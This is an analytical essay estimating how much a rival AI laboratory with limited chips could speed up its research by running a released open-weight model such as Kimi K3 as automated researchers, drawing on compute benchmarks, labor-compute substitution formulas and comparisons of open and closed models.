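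A rival can't use all its chips for research, because it also has customers to serve. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot could have used the chips serving those customers to run K3 as a researcher, but it would then have had to turn more customers away.

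Publishing K3's weights probably eased Moonshot's chip shortage a little, since other companies could serve the model from their own data centers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the magazine that an open release can "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have built. That helps meet customer demand, but Moonshot can't simply assign other companies' chips to its own experiments.

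A chip can run 168 hours a week, while a researcher works about 40. But chips break down, and agents often wait for commands to finish. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, only 4% of the agents' commands took longer than a minute, but those made up 85% of the time spent on commands. Lermen expects other agents to use the chips in the meantime, but if an agent waits so long that the chips drop its cached results, they have to process its whole history again when it resumes. It seems reasonable to assume that a well-managed cluster runs 70% of the time, or about 118 hours a week.

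### Kimi K3 on 2,000 chips

Suppose a rival has 10,000 chips and uses a fifth of them to run K3 as a researcher. Both numbers are invented. In the low case the chips are H200s, which the rival could buy under license. In the high case they are B300s, which it would have to rent abroad or smuggle. Running 70% of the time, 2,000 B300s process about 5.15 trillion tokens a week. One staff-equivalent is 150 million tokens a day, or 750 million in a five-day week, so the chips supply about 6,900 staff-equivalents.

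| Chips running K3 | If a researcher-day takes 150 million tokens | If it takes 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 H200s at 400 tokens per second | 450 | 70 |
| 2,000 B300s at 6,083 tokens per second | 6,900 | 1,000 |

The high case is about 100 times the low one. The choice of chip accounts for a factor of 15 and the token figure for a factor of nearly 7. Running time matters far less, since raising it from 70% to 90% would increase the number of researchers by less than a third.

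Milkweed's independent estimate, in *Compute as People*, is higher. Milkweed calculates that an H100, a chip of the same generation as the H200, takes about half an hour to do an hour of expert work on tasks that models can already solve. With the same running time, each H100 would supply almost six staff-equivalents, compared with 3.4 for a B300, a much faster chip, in the table's best case. The estimate was made when models were smaller, and it leaves out the chip time spent on failed attempts because it counts only tasks at which the models succeed. Still, it suggests that the high case isn't absurd.

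### Ways around the limit

Renting is the most direct way for a rival to get more chips. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of running K3 on a B300 at $0.10 per million tokens, or about $2.20 per chip per hour. At that rate, renting all 2,000 chips would cost roughly $40 million a year, so access is a much bigger obstacle than price. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, and a criminal case in which prosecutors accuse three people of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The November rule on remote access covers new chips bound for data centers like those in Southeast Asia. How well the rule works will affect the numbers in the table more than any improvement in K3 would.

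A rival could also buy tokens instead of chip time, because any company with enough hardware can host an open model. At Moonshot's own prices, 150 million tokens would cost about $70 if the rival reused cached text as much as Zhu and colleagues found. But the hosting company could see the rival's code and research plans. A secretive state project would not accept that, and many companies would hesitate.

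A rival short of chips could also run a smaller model. Developers can train one on the outputs of a larger model, which is called distillation. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's R1, which scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science, with a version distilled into a model of 32 billion parameters, which scored 62.1%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%. Epoch would be surprised if a model could shrink a hundredfold and keep the same broad range of abilities.

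A narrow range may be enough for some research, though. The Qwen model that Gao and colleagues fine-tuned came within about two points of K3 on PostTrainBench with one-eightieth as many parameters, few enough to fit on a single chip. A rival might use K3 to plan experiments and a much smaller model to carry out the routine ones. It would then get far more labor from its H200s than the table shows, but its staff would have to spend more time checking the small model's work on anything unfamiliar.

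Better software can run the same model faster on the same chips. One method, speculative decoding, uses a small model to guess the next several tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. With it, vLLM raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens per second. The method works best when chips have spare computing capacity, and chips processing a large batch have much less of it, so it would be wrong to multiply the table's figures by three.

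The H200 probably has more room for improvement, so its low figure is probably temporary. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes the chip's poor results partly to K3's size and partly to a lack of kernels tuned for that generation of chips, which neither Nvidia nor the makers of vLLM had made a priority. A rival with thousands of H200s has a strong reason to write those kernels, and K3 is good enough at writing kernels to do much of the work itself.

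### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand researchers

In the table, every staff-equivalent counts as a separate person with something useful to do. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* why research doesn't work like that. A factory that doubles its workers and machines can make a second copy of every product and sell both. But if two research teams do the same work, the second result is nearly worthless, because anyone can already use the first.

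Copies of one model are especially likely to repeat each other. Even the nine agents in the weak-to-strong study did so when left to choose their own directions. A rival can vary the instructions or fine-tune several versions of the model, but somebody still has to think of a thousand different things worth trying.

The work also has to be divided among the agents and the results combined. Two agents may change the same piece of code in incompatible ways, or find improvements that work separately but not together. Shared notes can help, but agents spend tokens reading them, and with a thousand agents, no agent can read everything.

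AI agents still need human help with much of their work. Tunguz reports that OpenAI's agents worked 3.14 eight-hour days for each human shift, and that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human help. If each of a rival's researchers can supervise about three agents, a staff of 200 can supervise about 600, even if the rival's chips could run more.

Agents also have to wait for experiments, and adding more agents doesn't make a two-day training run finish sooner. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) describes interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, who considered a case in which each employee was replaced by 30 copies thinking 30 times as fast. They expected compute for experiments to limit progress even with this 900-fold increase in labor, though they also thought the copies could learn considerably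 more from each experiment. In the high case, 6,900 staff-equivalents would share the rival's other 8,000 chips, or little more than one chip each.

The work that the model can't do sets another limit. In the earlier example, people still had to do 40% of the research. If the rival has 200 researchers and they do only that 40%, the laboratory can do the work of 500 researchers, and the model's share is 300 staff-equivalents. If the proportions stay fixed, any model capacity beyond that would go unused.

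Three of the four results in the table are above 300 staff-equivalents. In the best case, the rival would need fewer than 90 B300s to reach 300, and it could return the other 1,900 to its experiments. In the worst case, it would need about 8,900 H200s, nearly every chip it owns. With only 2,000 H200s, it would get 70 staff-equivalents, and its 200 researchers could do about a third more work.

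## How labor and compute combine into research speed

A rival that uses some of its chips to run AI researchers has fewer left for experiments, but more thinking can make up for some of that loss. A researcher with time to spare can design a better experiment, drop a weak idea before using chips to test it, or get the answer from a smaller model. But many machine learning ideas that look sound on paper fail when tested, and often the only way to find out is to run the experiment.

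### The formula

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. For AI research it is:

research effort = [a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r]^(1/r)

K is experiment compute and L is research labor, human and artificial together. Both are multiples of what the rival has before the release, so the rival starts with K = L = 1 and an effort of 1. The parameter a is the weight on compute. At a = 0.5, either 1% more compute or 1% more labor initially raises the rival's effort by about 0.5%.

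The number r sets how easily labor and compute can replace each other. People usually quote it as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that spends its budget well will raise its compute per researcher by 2% when the elasticity is 2, but by only 0.2% when it is 0.2.

With an elasticity above 1, enough labor can make up for any shortage of chips. Below 1, r is negative and the scarcer input limits research. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a·L^(1−a), and extra labor always helps, but by less and less. With a = 0.5, doubling the effort through labor alone requires four times the labor.

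An elasticity below 1 also puts a ceiling on what labor can do. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note by Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a = 0.5 and r = −0.2, an elasticity of 0.83. Because r is negative, L^r shrinks as labor grows. It is 1 when L = 1, about 0.4 when L = 100 and 0.06 when L is a million. With unlimited labor it vanishes, which leaves:

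research effort = [0.5·K^(−0.2)]^(−5) = 2^5·K = 32K

If experiment compute stays at 1, effort cannot rise more than 32-fold, no matter how many researchers join or how clever they are. A million times the labor would raise it about 24-fold.

### The rival's best split

Suppose the rival can move a share s of its chips from experiments to running the released model. Experiment compute falls from 1 to K = 1 − s, and labor rises from 1 to L = 1 + 20s. The 20 is invented, but it fits the earlier example. At that value, a rival with 200 researchers and 10,000 chips would get 800 staff-equivalents by running the model on 2,000 of its chips. That is between the best H200 result (450) and the worst B300 result (1,000).

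The rival should keep moving chips until the last one does as much good running the model as it would running experiments. With a = 0.5, it reaches that point when the ratio of labor to compute, L/K, equals 20 raised to the power of the elasticity. The ratio is 1.8 at an elasticity of 0.2, about 12 at 0.83, and 400 at 2. Solving for s gives the rival's best split and the effort it gets:

| Elasticity | r | Ceiling with unlimited labor (K = 1) | Best share of chips for AI researchers | Research effort |
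|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4 | 1.19x | 4% | 1.12x |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5.7x | 26% | 1.72x |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32x | 35% | 1.95x |
| 1 | 0 | None | 48% | 2.35x |
| 2 | 0.5 | None | 95% | 5.5x |

So the same download could increase research by 12% or multiply it more than fivefold. The result depends less on the number of researchers the chips can run than on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.83, replacing the 20 with 5 gives 1.27x and replacing it with 100 gives 3.3x. That twentyfold difference in the supply of AI labor changes the result by a factor of 2.6, compared with a factor of almost five between the top and bottom rows.

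A rival can also give the model too many chips. If it gave the model a fifth of its chips, as in the earlier example, its research effort would rise 1.84x at an elasticity of 0.83, nearly as much as with the best split. At an elasticity of 0.2, its effort would fall by about 5%, because running fewer experiments would reduce it by more than 800 new AI researchers could raise it.

Two assumptions in the table overstate the gain from the release. The first is compute's weight, a = 0.5, which is convenient but probably too low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a developer spends its budget well, each input's share of spending equals its weight in research effort. The paper cites an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing a model went on researchers' salaries. That suggests a weight for compute nearer two-thirds,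 which would lower the gain at an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 from 1.95x to 1.37x and the ceiling from 32x to about 8x.

The table also treats every staff-equivalent as interchangeable with a person. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI. Each chip supplies more research labor, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Downloading the model gives the rival much more labor per chip but may do little to shrink that share. In the earlier example, people had to do 40% of the work, so total labor could rise only to 2.5 times its old level. With that limit, the gain is 1.48x at an elasticity of 0.83 and 1.62x at 2. At 0.2 it stays at 1.12x, because the rival would have used less labor than the limit allows anyway. The elasticity therefore matters most for a model that can do nearly all of the research.

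### From effort to progress

Doubling research effort does not double the speed of progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the formula inside a larger equation:

improvement in methods per year = θ·A^φ·(research effort)^λ

A is how good the methods already are, and θ is a constant that sets the general level of productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for the productivity lost when many people work at once. If λ were 0.7, a 1.95-fold rise in effort would raise the pace 1.6-fold, and a 5.5-fold rise would raise it 3.3-fold. If the number of staff-equivalents has already been reduced to account for duplicated work, setting λ below 1 would count the same loss twice.

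The exponent φ measures how earlier discoveries affect later ones. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so effort has had to grow about as fast as efficiency.

A simple case consistent with that record has λ = 1 and φ = 0, where a given amount of effort always adds the same absolute amount of efficiency. Suppose the rival's methods would have become 3 times as efficient in a year, a gain of 2 over the starting level of 1. With 1.95 times the effort, the gain is 3.9 and the methods end the year 4.9 times as efficient. Treating the extra effort as 1.95 years of progress at the original growth rate would ignore diminishing returns and give 3^1.95, or about 8.5.

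On the same assumptions, the rival's advantage levels off. Its methods end up 1.95 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. If efficiency triples each year, that is a lead of about seven months over where the rival would have been. The lead is about five weeks in the 1.12x case and about a year and a half in the 5.5x case. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Daniel Eth, estimates higher returns to research. It finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would make each lead longer.

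More research effort doesn't shorten every delay. Davidson and Eth count the training of each new generation of models, which can take months, as a separate obstacle to rapid progress. A rival that develops a better training method still has to train a model with it.

### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the behavior of AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 yearly observations in all, covering staff numbers, wages, computation and the rental price of chips. If companies minimize their costs, the formula implies:

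ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The slope of that line is the elasticity. Over the decade, the price of compute fell steeply relative to wages, and the laboratories bought far more compute per employee. The baseline estimate of the elasticity is 2.58, which suggests that labor and compute are good substitutes.

But small experiments that were useful in 2018 may reveal little about models thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the newest model. The price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages because the models have grown so much, yet laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. Companies don't usually do that when a cheaper substitute is available. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative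 elasticity, but the margin of error easily includes zero, which would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

For the rival, an elasticity of 2.58 would give a 6.8-fold rise in effort, with 99% of the chips running the model, while an elasticity of zero would give no gain. Both estimates come from the same data, so the data are little help in predicting how much the rival would gain.

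Neither estimate deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the baseline version were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't change the result, but it changes it completely. The baseline is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated, and another method lowered it to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but only an elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on the gain. For the rival the difference is small, though, because 0.89 still gives a gain of about 2.1x.

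The near-frontier version has a worse problem. It measures a lab's supply of near-frontier experiments as research compute divided by training compute. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the supply constant, so the data can't show much about the effect of changing it. This version's close fit is also partly an artifact of training compute appearing on both sides of the equation.

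Critics also objected that laboratories may have bought chips to serve customers or to prepare for later, so their purchases needn't reflect what researchers needed that year. The wage data rest largely on salaries, but much of the staff's pay is in shares, whose value has soared. The baseline also leaves out gains from better algorithms, which get more from each chip. Counting these gains would raise the amount of effective compute and lower its price by the same factor, pulling the estimate of 2.58 toward 1. A year later, Whitfill and Wu both worked on a paper by Cunningham and colleagues that calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

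### The dispute over bottlenecks

Because there is so little direct evidence, people have argued from analogies and from what researchers could do with abundant labor. Davidson quotes an Epoch AI argument based on manufacturing, where economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at 0.7. If AI research is similar, unlimited labor could speed it up only about sixfold.

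Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research. Estimates from elsewhere in the economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100, but Davidson finds anything below 10 implausible for AI. An unlimited number of researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, tune every piece of code and think much harder about what to try. Davidson's view is a judgment, formed partly in conversation with AI researchers, but the difference between the two kinds of work is real, since a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment.

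Most estimates measure what happens within a year or so of a change in labor, and longer studies find higher elasticities. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to reorganize around whatever is abundant. A rival would also have to reorganize, by building systems that sift thousands of proposals before running any on its chips. Davidson thinks fast AI workers could do this in days or weeks. A laboratory whose human staff must approve each change would need longer.

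Davidson also argues that future AI researchers might be better as well as more numerous, whereas the economic estimates only describe adding more workers. Eight AI researchers in a survey that Davidson cites gave a median guess that progress would go six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. This argument applies less well to today's open models, since nothing in Kimi K3's scores suggests that it would improve the quality of a good laboratory's thinking that way. A stronger model might, in which case a formula that counts only the number of researchers would understate the value of its release.

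Epoch AI's more recent argument for strong bottlenecks is that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, replacing an older type of network with a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in small runs and 26 in runs thirty times larger. Extrapolating to the size of recent models gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold. Most of the measured progress came from this switch and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

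If that is typical, a laboratory with few chips has two disadvantages. Its small experiments may not show which ideas will help in a large run, as may have happened in the weak-to-strong study, and it lacks the chips for the large run in which those ideas would help most. Epoch AI cautions, however, that the researchers extrapolated the trend to about 100,000 times the compute of their largest experiments, and that models kept improving over the following year without much growth in training compute. Better data probably explains part of that improvement, and the rival can improve its data with relatively few chips.

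Epoch AI adds that companies with plenty of compute made most of the biggest advances, including modern language models, the laws that predict how performance grows with scale, and models that reason before answering. DeepSeek's more efficient attention method is an exception. But the richest labs also hire the most sought-after researchers, and pay junior staff about twice what DeepSeek does, so it's unclear how much of their success came from chips and how much from talent.

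*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes an even stronger view. In its model, the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows in proportion to compute, and a slowdown in compute delays some abilities by years. If that held for a single company, a rival with a fixed stock of chips would gain little from extra labor. But the model is based on the steady growth of both compute and task length from 2019 to 2025. The number of researchers also grew steadily over that period, so it is hard to tell how much compute and labor each contributed to the growth in task length.

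Davidson's estimate and the manufacturing estimate imply similar effects from a release. Davidson's preferred range for r, from −0.2 to 0, corresponds to elasticities between 0.83 and 1, and would multiply the rival's research speed by 1.95 to 2.35. The manufacturing figure gives about 1.7. The maximum speedups from adding labor differ much more, at about 6x for the manufacturing figure and 32x or more for Davidson's range, but a rival with eight or ten times its old labor would be far below Davidson's maximum. The effect would be much smaller if the elasticity were far below anything in manufacturing, such as 0.2. The best argument for an elasticity that low is that useful experiments have to be large.

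### When better methods stretch the chips

The formula shows how much research effort the rival can make at a single moment, with the chips and methods it has then. It leaves out what happens once that effort produces better methods. An alternative is to hold the number of chips constant and track how the methods change over time.

In the simplest model, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* examines, progress comes from thinking alone. More efficient methods let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still more efficient methods. If doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency, each round goes faster than the last. Epoch AI warns that this model overstates the acceleration if progress also needs experiments and better software doesn't greatly reduce the compute they need.

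Davidson expects better software to reduce the compute each experiment needs. When training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so K grows along with L even without new chips. But in Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version, the newest models grow as fast as the methods improve, so the number of full-size experiments stays the same.

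Davidson replies that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over ten years in which the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run fell sharply, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. This is a good argument about the world as a whole but a weaker one about a single laboratory, because the industry concentrated its chips in a few companies, and each of them may have been able to run as many large experiments as before.

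A rival trying to catch up may have an easier time here than the leader. It is aiming for a level of ability that somebody has already reached, and experiments at that level take less compute every year. This advantage ends when it catches up and has to test ideas at sizes nobody has tried.

Today's models would not give a rival a self-sustaining acceleration in research. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback from better AI to faster research has been getting stronger but is still too weak to do this. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is below 1 and compute is fixed, growth in their model becomes explosive only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances, which they think is fairly implausible.

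### Where laboratories spend their compute

Companies behave as if experiments matter. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three developers spent on R&D compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released. The figures for MiniMax and Zhipu come from documents the companies filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

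| Company | Period | Compute spending on R&D | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder went on experiments, generating artificial training data, and models the companies never released, so it somewhat overstates spending on experiments alone. The shares are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, which Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. The shares are also of spending, and because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, experiments make up a smaller share of the computation.

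Still, the pattern holds for a company that spent 35 times as much as MiniMax. It is more surprising at the two Chinese companies, because a developer behind the leaders can read their papers and copy what works, so it should need fewer trials of its own. MiniMax puts a larger share of its compute into final runs than OpenAI does, but Zhipu's share is barely larger than OpenAI's. Both Chinese companies evidently still had to do most of the experimenting themselves, despite knowing what others had achieved.

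These figures also cast doubt on the ratio used in the four-laboratory estimates. Whitfill and Wu assumed three units of training for each unit of research, whereas OpenAI's spending in 2024 was closer to one unit of final training for every nine of everything else. The two ratios may be based on different definitions of research and training. An error in the assumed ratio would do no harm if it stayed the same every year, because the constant in the equation would absorb it, but nobody knows whether it stayed the same.

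The large share of spending that goes to experiments is a reason to give compute a high weight, a, in the formula, but it doesn't show what r is. Laboratories chose these budgets when the alternative to another experiment was another highly paid researcher, and the downloaded model would do that work for much less money. The spending does show that most of a rival's research chips are not committed to a final training run, so the rival could move some of them from experiments to running the model.

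### Experiments that could settle it

The most direct test would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labor and experiment compute and measure each team's progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labor instead of the number of people would be cheaper and closer to the rival's situation.

They also suggest a cheaper method, in which a laboratory asks its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. With a = 0.5, doubling the researchers alone raises effort 1.17x at an elasticity of 0.2, 1.40x at 0.83 and 1.46x at 2. The answers would therefore expose a severe bottleneck, but no manager can tell 1.40x from 1.46x. The survey should also ask about ten times the researchers, because the same three elasticities then give 1.19x, 2.8x and 4.3x, which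 are easier to tell apart. This supports another of Davidson's complaints, that economists usually observe only about a twofold variation in the ratio of labor to capital and then extrapolate to changes thousands of times larger.

How a laboratory divides its chips is further evidence about the elasticity. In the rival's case, the best share for AI researchers is about 4%, 35% or 95% at elasticities of 0.2, 0.83 and 2 respectively, and at 0.83 it stays close to a third whether the multiplier is 5, 20 or 100. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI didn't give the present level, which would be much more informative than the growth.

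METR has begun to put the costs of tokens, experiments and human labor on one scale. Its July 2026 trial used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. After spending more than $10,000 on agent runs, it estimated that people become better value than AI agents above a budget somewhere between zero and $3,000. Agents were therefore better value only for small, early gains, if at all.

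A developer considering a release could adapt this by giving its model a fixed budget of chip time for a research task, counting both the model's own running time and its experiments against the budget, and trying different splits between the two. Extra labor would be worth little to a rival if results peaked when the model used a few percent of the budget, and a good deal if they were still improving at a third or more. The developer should repeat the test with experiments on larger models, because experiments in a contest like the NanoGPT speedrun need little compute, and the argument for a severe bottleneck is that full-size experiments need a lot.

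## What the rival would have without the release

In the earlier example, the 1.95-fold rise in research effort from running the released model is relative to a laboratory that uses no AI. Real rivals have their own models and can download others. The counterfactual gain from the release excludes what the rival would have achieved with those models, so it can be close to zero even when the released model is very good.

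### Who releases what

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese. In a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) listed the key open releases since 2023. Chinese laboratories made two of the eight from 2023 and 2024, and nine of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026; the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss. At least a dozen Chinese institutions now produce state-of-the-art models, according to a Stanford analysis covered in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

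Moonshot AI already had Kimi K3.1 Pro when it published the weights on November 4, so the release gave new research labor only to others, including American companies. A small American AI developer can use the published weights for research. Airbnb and Coinbase now use Chinese open models, according to The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026).

So a release can give a Chinese rival more research labor only if the model comes from another developer. An American company could publish a model stronger than any that Chinese laboratories have, or one Chinese laboratory could supply its model to the others.

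Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, is the best American open-weight model, but it isn't that strong. Amazon (2026) compared it with K3.1 Pro on twelve tests. K3.1 Pro scored higher on eight of the nine public tests, and Ergo scored higher on the three that Amazon had built from its own work. Ergo also finished Amazon's coding tasks in about two-thirds of the time K3.1 Pro took, which would matter to a laboratory short of chips. Apart from that speed, a Chinese developer that already had K3.1 Pro gained little from Ergo's release.

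Chinese laboratories already supply one another with models. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* records how 18 models did working alone, mostly for days, on a version of the training contest that METR also used. The task was to improve the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Moonshot's Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap to the human record, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max 25%, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 20% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12%. The Qwen and DeepSeek runs had not finished, so those scores may rise. If the differences hold, DeepSeek would get much better research help from Kimi K3 than from its own model.

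### The best alternative

Without the release, the rival could still use its own models, earlier open releases, paid access to closed models and its human researchers. Most laboratories use several of these together, so an estimate of the speed-up should compare the best combination the rival could manage with the new model against the best it could manage without it.

For a rival with money but few chips, paid access can be better than open weights because the model runs on the seller's chips. In the earlier case, where people still have to do 40% of the research and the elasticity of substitution is 0.83, the rival's research effort rises to 1.48 times its old level if it runs the model on its own chips. It rises to 1.55 times if the rival buys the same AI labor and keeps all its chips for experiments. A Western startup that can buy access to a stronger closed model may therefore gain nothing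 from an open release.

A secret state project, however, could not buy access to a model without the seller seeing its work. Epoch AI also points out that the leading companies can keep their most powerful models private or sell them only to chosen customers. The same release can therefore help one rival a great deal and another not at all.

Hiring is the most expensive alternative. By Epoch AI's figures, a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In the running example, the model does the work of at most 300 people, who would cost $30 million to $60 million a year at that salary. Renting enough B300 chips to do the same work would cost less than $2 million in the best case. A small startup couldn't afford to pay 300 researchers. Alibaba could easily afford either option, so the obstacle for a company of its size is finding that many good researchers quickly.

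Suppose the rival already runs an open model that supplies half as much labor per chip as the new one. The multiplier in the formula is 10 for the existing model and 20 for the new one. At an elasticity of 0.83, the existing model already raises the rival's research effort to 1.56 times what it would be with no AI. The release raises this to 1.95 times, a gain of 25%, compared with 95% if the rival had no AI before the release.

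The gain also ends when the rival gets an equally good model from somewhere else. If a given amount of effort always adds the same amount of efficiency, as in the earlier example, then:

lead gained = time until an equal model arrives × (1 − effort without the release ÷ effort with it)

If an equal model arrives after four months, the release gives the rival a lead of 4 × (1 − 1.56 ÷ 1.95) = 0.8 months, so it reaches every later milestone about three and a half weeks sooner. Crediting the release with the whole 1.95-fold speed-up for a year would have given a lead of almost six months.

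That example assumes that the new model only does more of the same work. If people still have to do 40% of the research with either model, doubling the labor per chip raises effort only from 1.42 to 1.48. If the new model can also take over some of the people's work, cutting their share to 22%, effort rises to 1.80. The most important question about a release is therefore what research the new model can do that the rival's present models can't.

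### How long the gain lasts

The four months in the example is close to the average delay between closed and open models that Epoch AI found for the first five months of 2026. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. For each day, it took the best open model and looked back to the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher. Between January 2023 and October 2025, the average had been three months.

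*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since the release of the first publicly available closed model to match its score on an Artificial Analysis index. On December 3, Ergo was 177 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 93, up from 64 when its weights came out. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so an average over several releases is a better guide than the figure for any one date.

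Open models are further behind in some abilities, such as hacking. Lee and Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the gap at six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates four to seven months for two earlier models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

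The gap is also wider on tests that developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 8 to 10 months on those with private test data and 4 to 6 months on those with public data. Epoch AI thinks its own estimate of the gap may be too low for the same reason.

None of these figures is for AI research. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets a little closer by using METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete, and finds a gap of about 4.4 months. Amazon's comparison is more useful here because it includes FrontierML, a public machine-learning test, and a set of very long tasks of Amazon's own:

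| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Opus 4.8 | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 60.1 | 71.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| FrontierML (machine learning) | 29.6 | 24.5 | 16.9 | 42.9 | 57.5 | 53.5 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's long tasks) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 5.7 | 44.9 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on DeepSWE, but on FrontierSWE v2, another public test of software engineering, it scored 29.3 and Fable 5.2 scored 69.9. On FrontierML it scored a little over half as much as Anthropic's two best models, and less than a quarter as much on the long tasks. It still beat Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's flagship until June, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), on all three tests in the table. So the best open model is between the closed models of the spring and those of the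 autumn. Closed models improved so fast over those months that a lag of half a year or less can mean a twofold difference in score.

If an American company published a model as good as Opus 5.5, every rival could download a model that scores about twice as high as K3.1 Pro on machine-learning work. Without the release, rivals might wait three to eight months for an open equivalent, judging by recent lags.

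Matching the leader's best unreleased model could take the rival longer. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and a rival can't learn from the outputs of a model that nobody outside has used. But restricting access has not produced a long lead so far, at least in hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open model with strong hacking abilities arrived within five months of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected users.

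The recent lags also depend on developers continuing to publish their models. Epoch AI observes that companies change their minds about this. Baidu turned to open weights after DeepSeek's R1, while Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, mentions reports that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. Such restrictions would leave developers outside China with weaker alternatives, so an American release would help them more. Chinese laboratories might still be able to share models with each other.

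### Three ways to catch up on methods

A rival also needs insight, and it gets much of that without any release. In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI examined three ways a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up: inventing better methods faster than they do, copying their methods, or training on their models' outputs. For each, Epoch AI asks whether it helps the laboratory with few chips more than those with many, because a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if both sides become twice as efficient.

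Invention is the only one of these that could put the rival ahead. Scarcity may even help, because a laboratory short of chips has more reason to try unproven ideas that save compute. The leader has more to lose if it tries an unproven method in a huge training run. DeepSeek's best-known methods fit this account. MLA (multi-head latent attention) reduces the memory a model needs for text it has already processed. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) trains a model by comparing several of its own answers to the same question.

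Epoch AI expects that if invention favors anyone, it will favor the leaders, because they run more experiments and pay their staff better. A released model would give the rival more labor for invention, but the leaders already have the same kind of labor.

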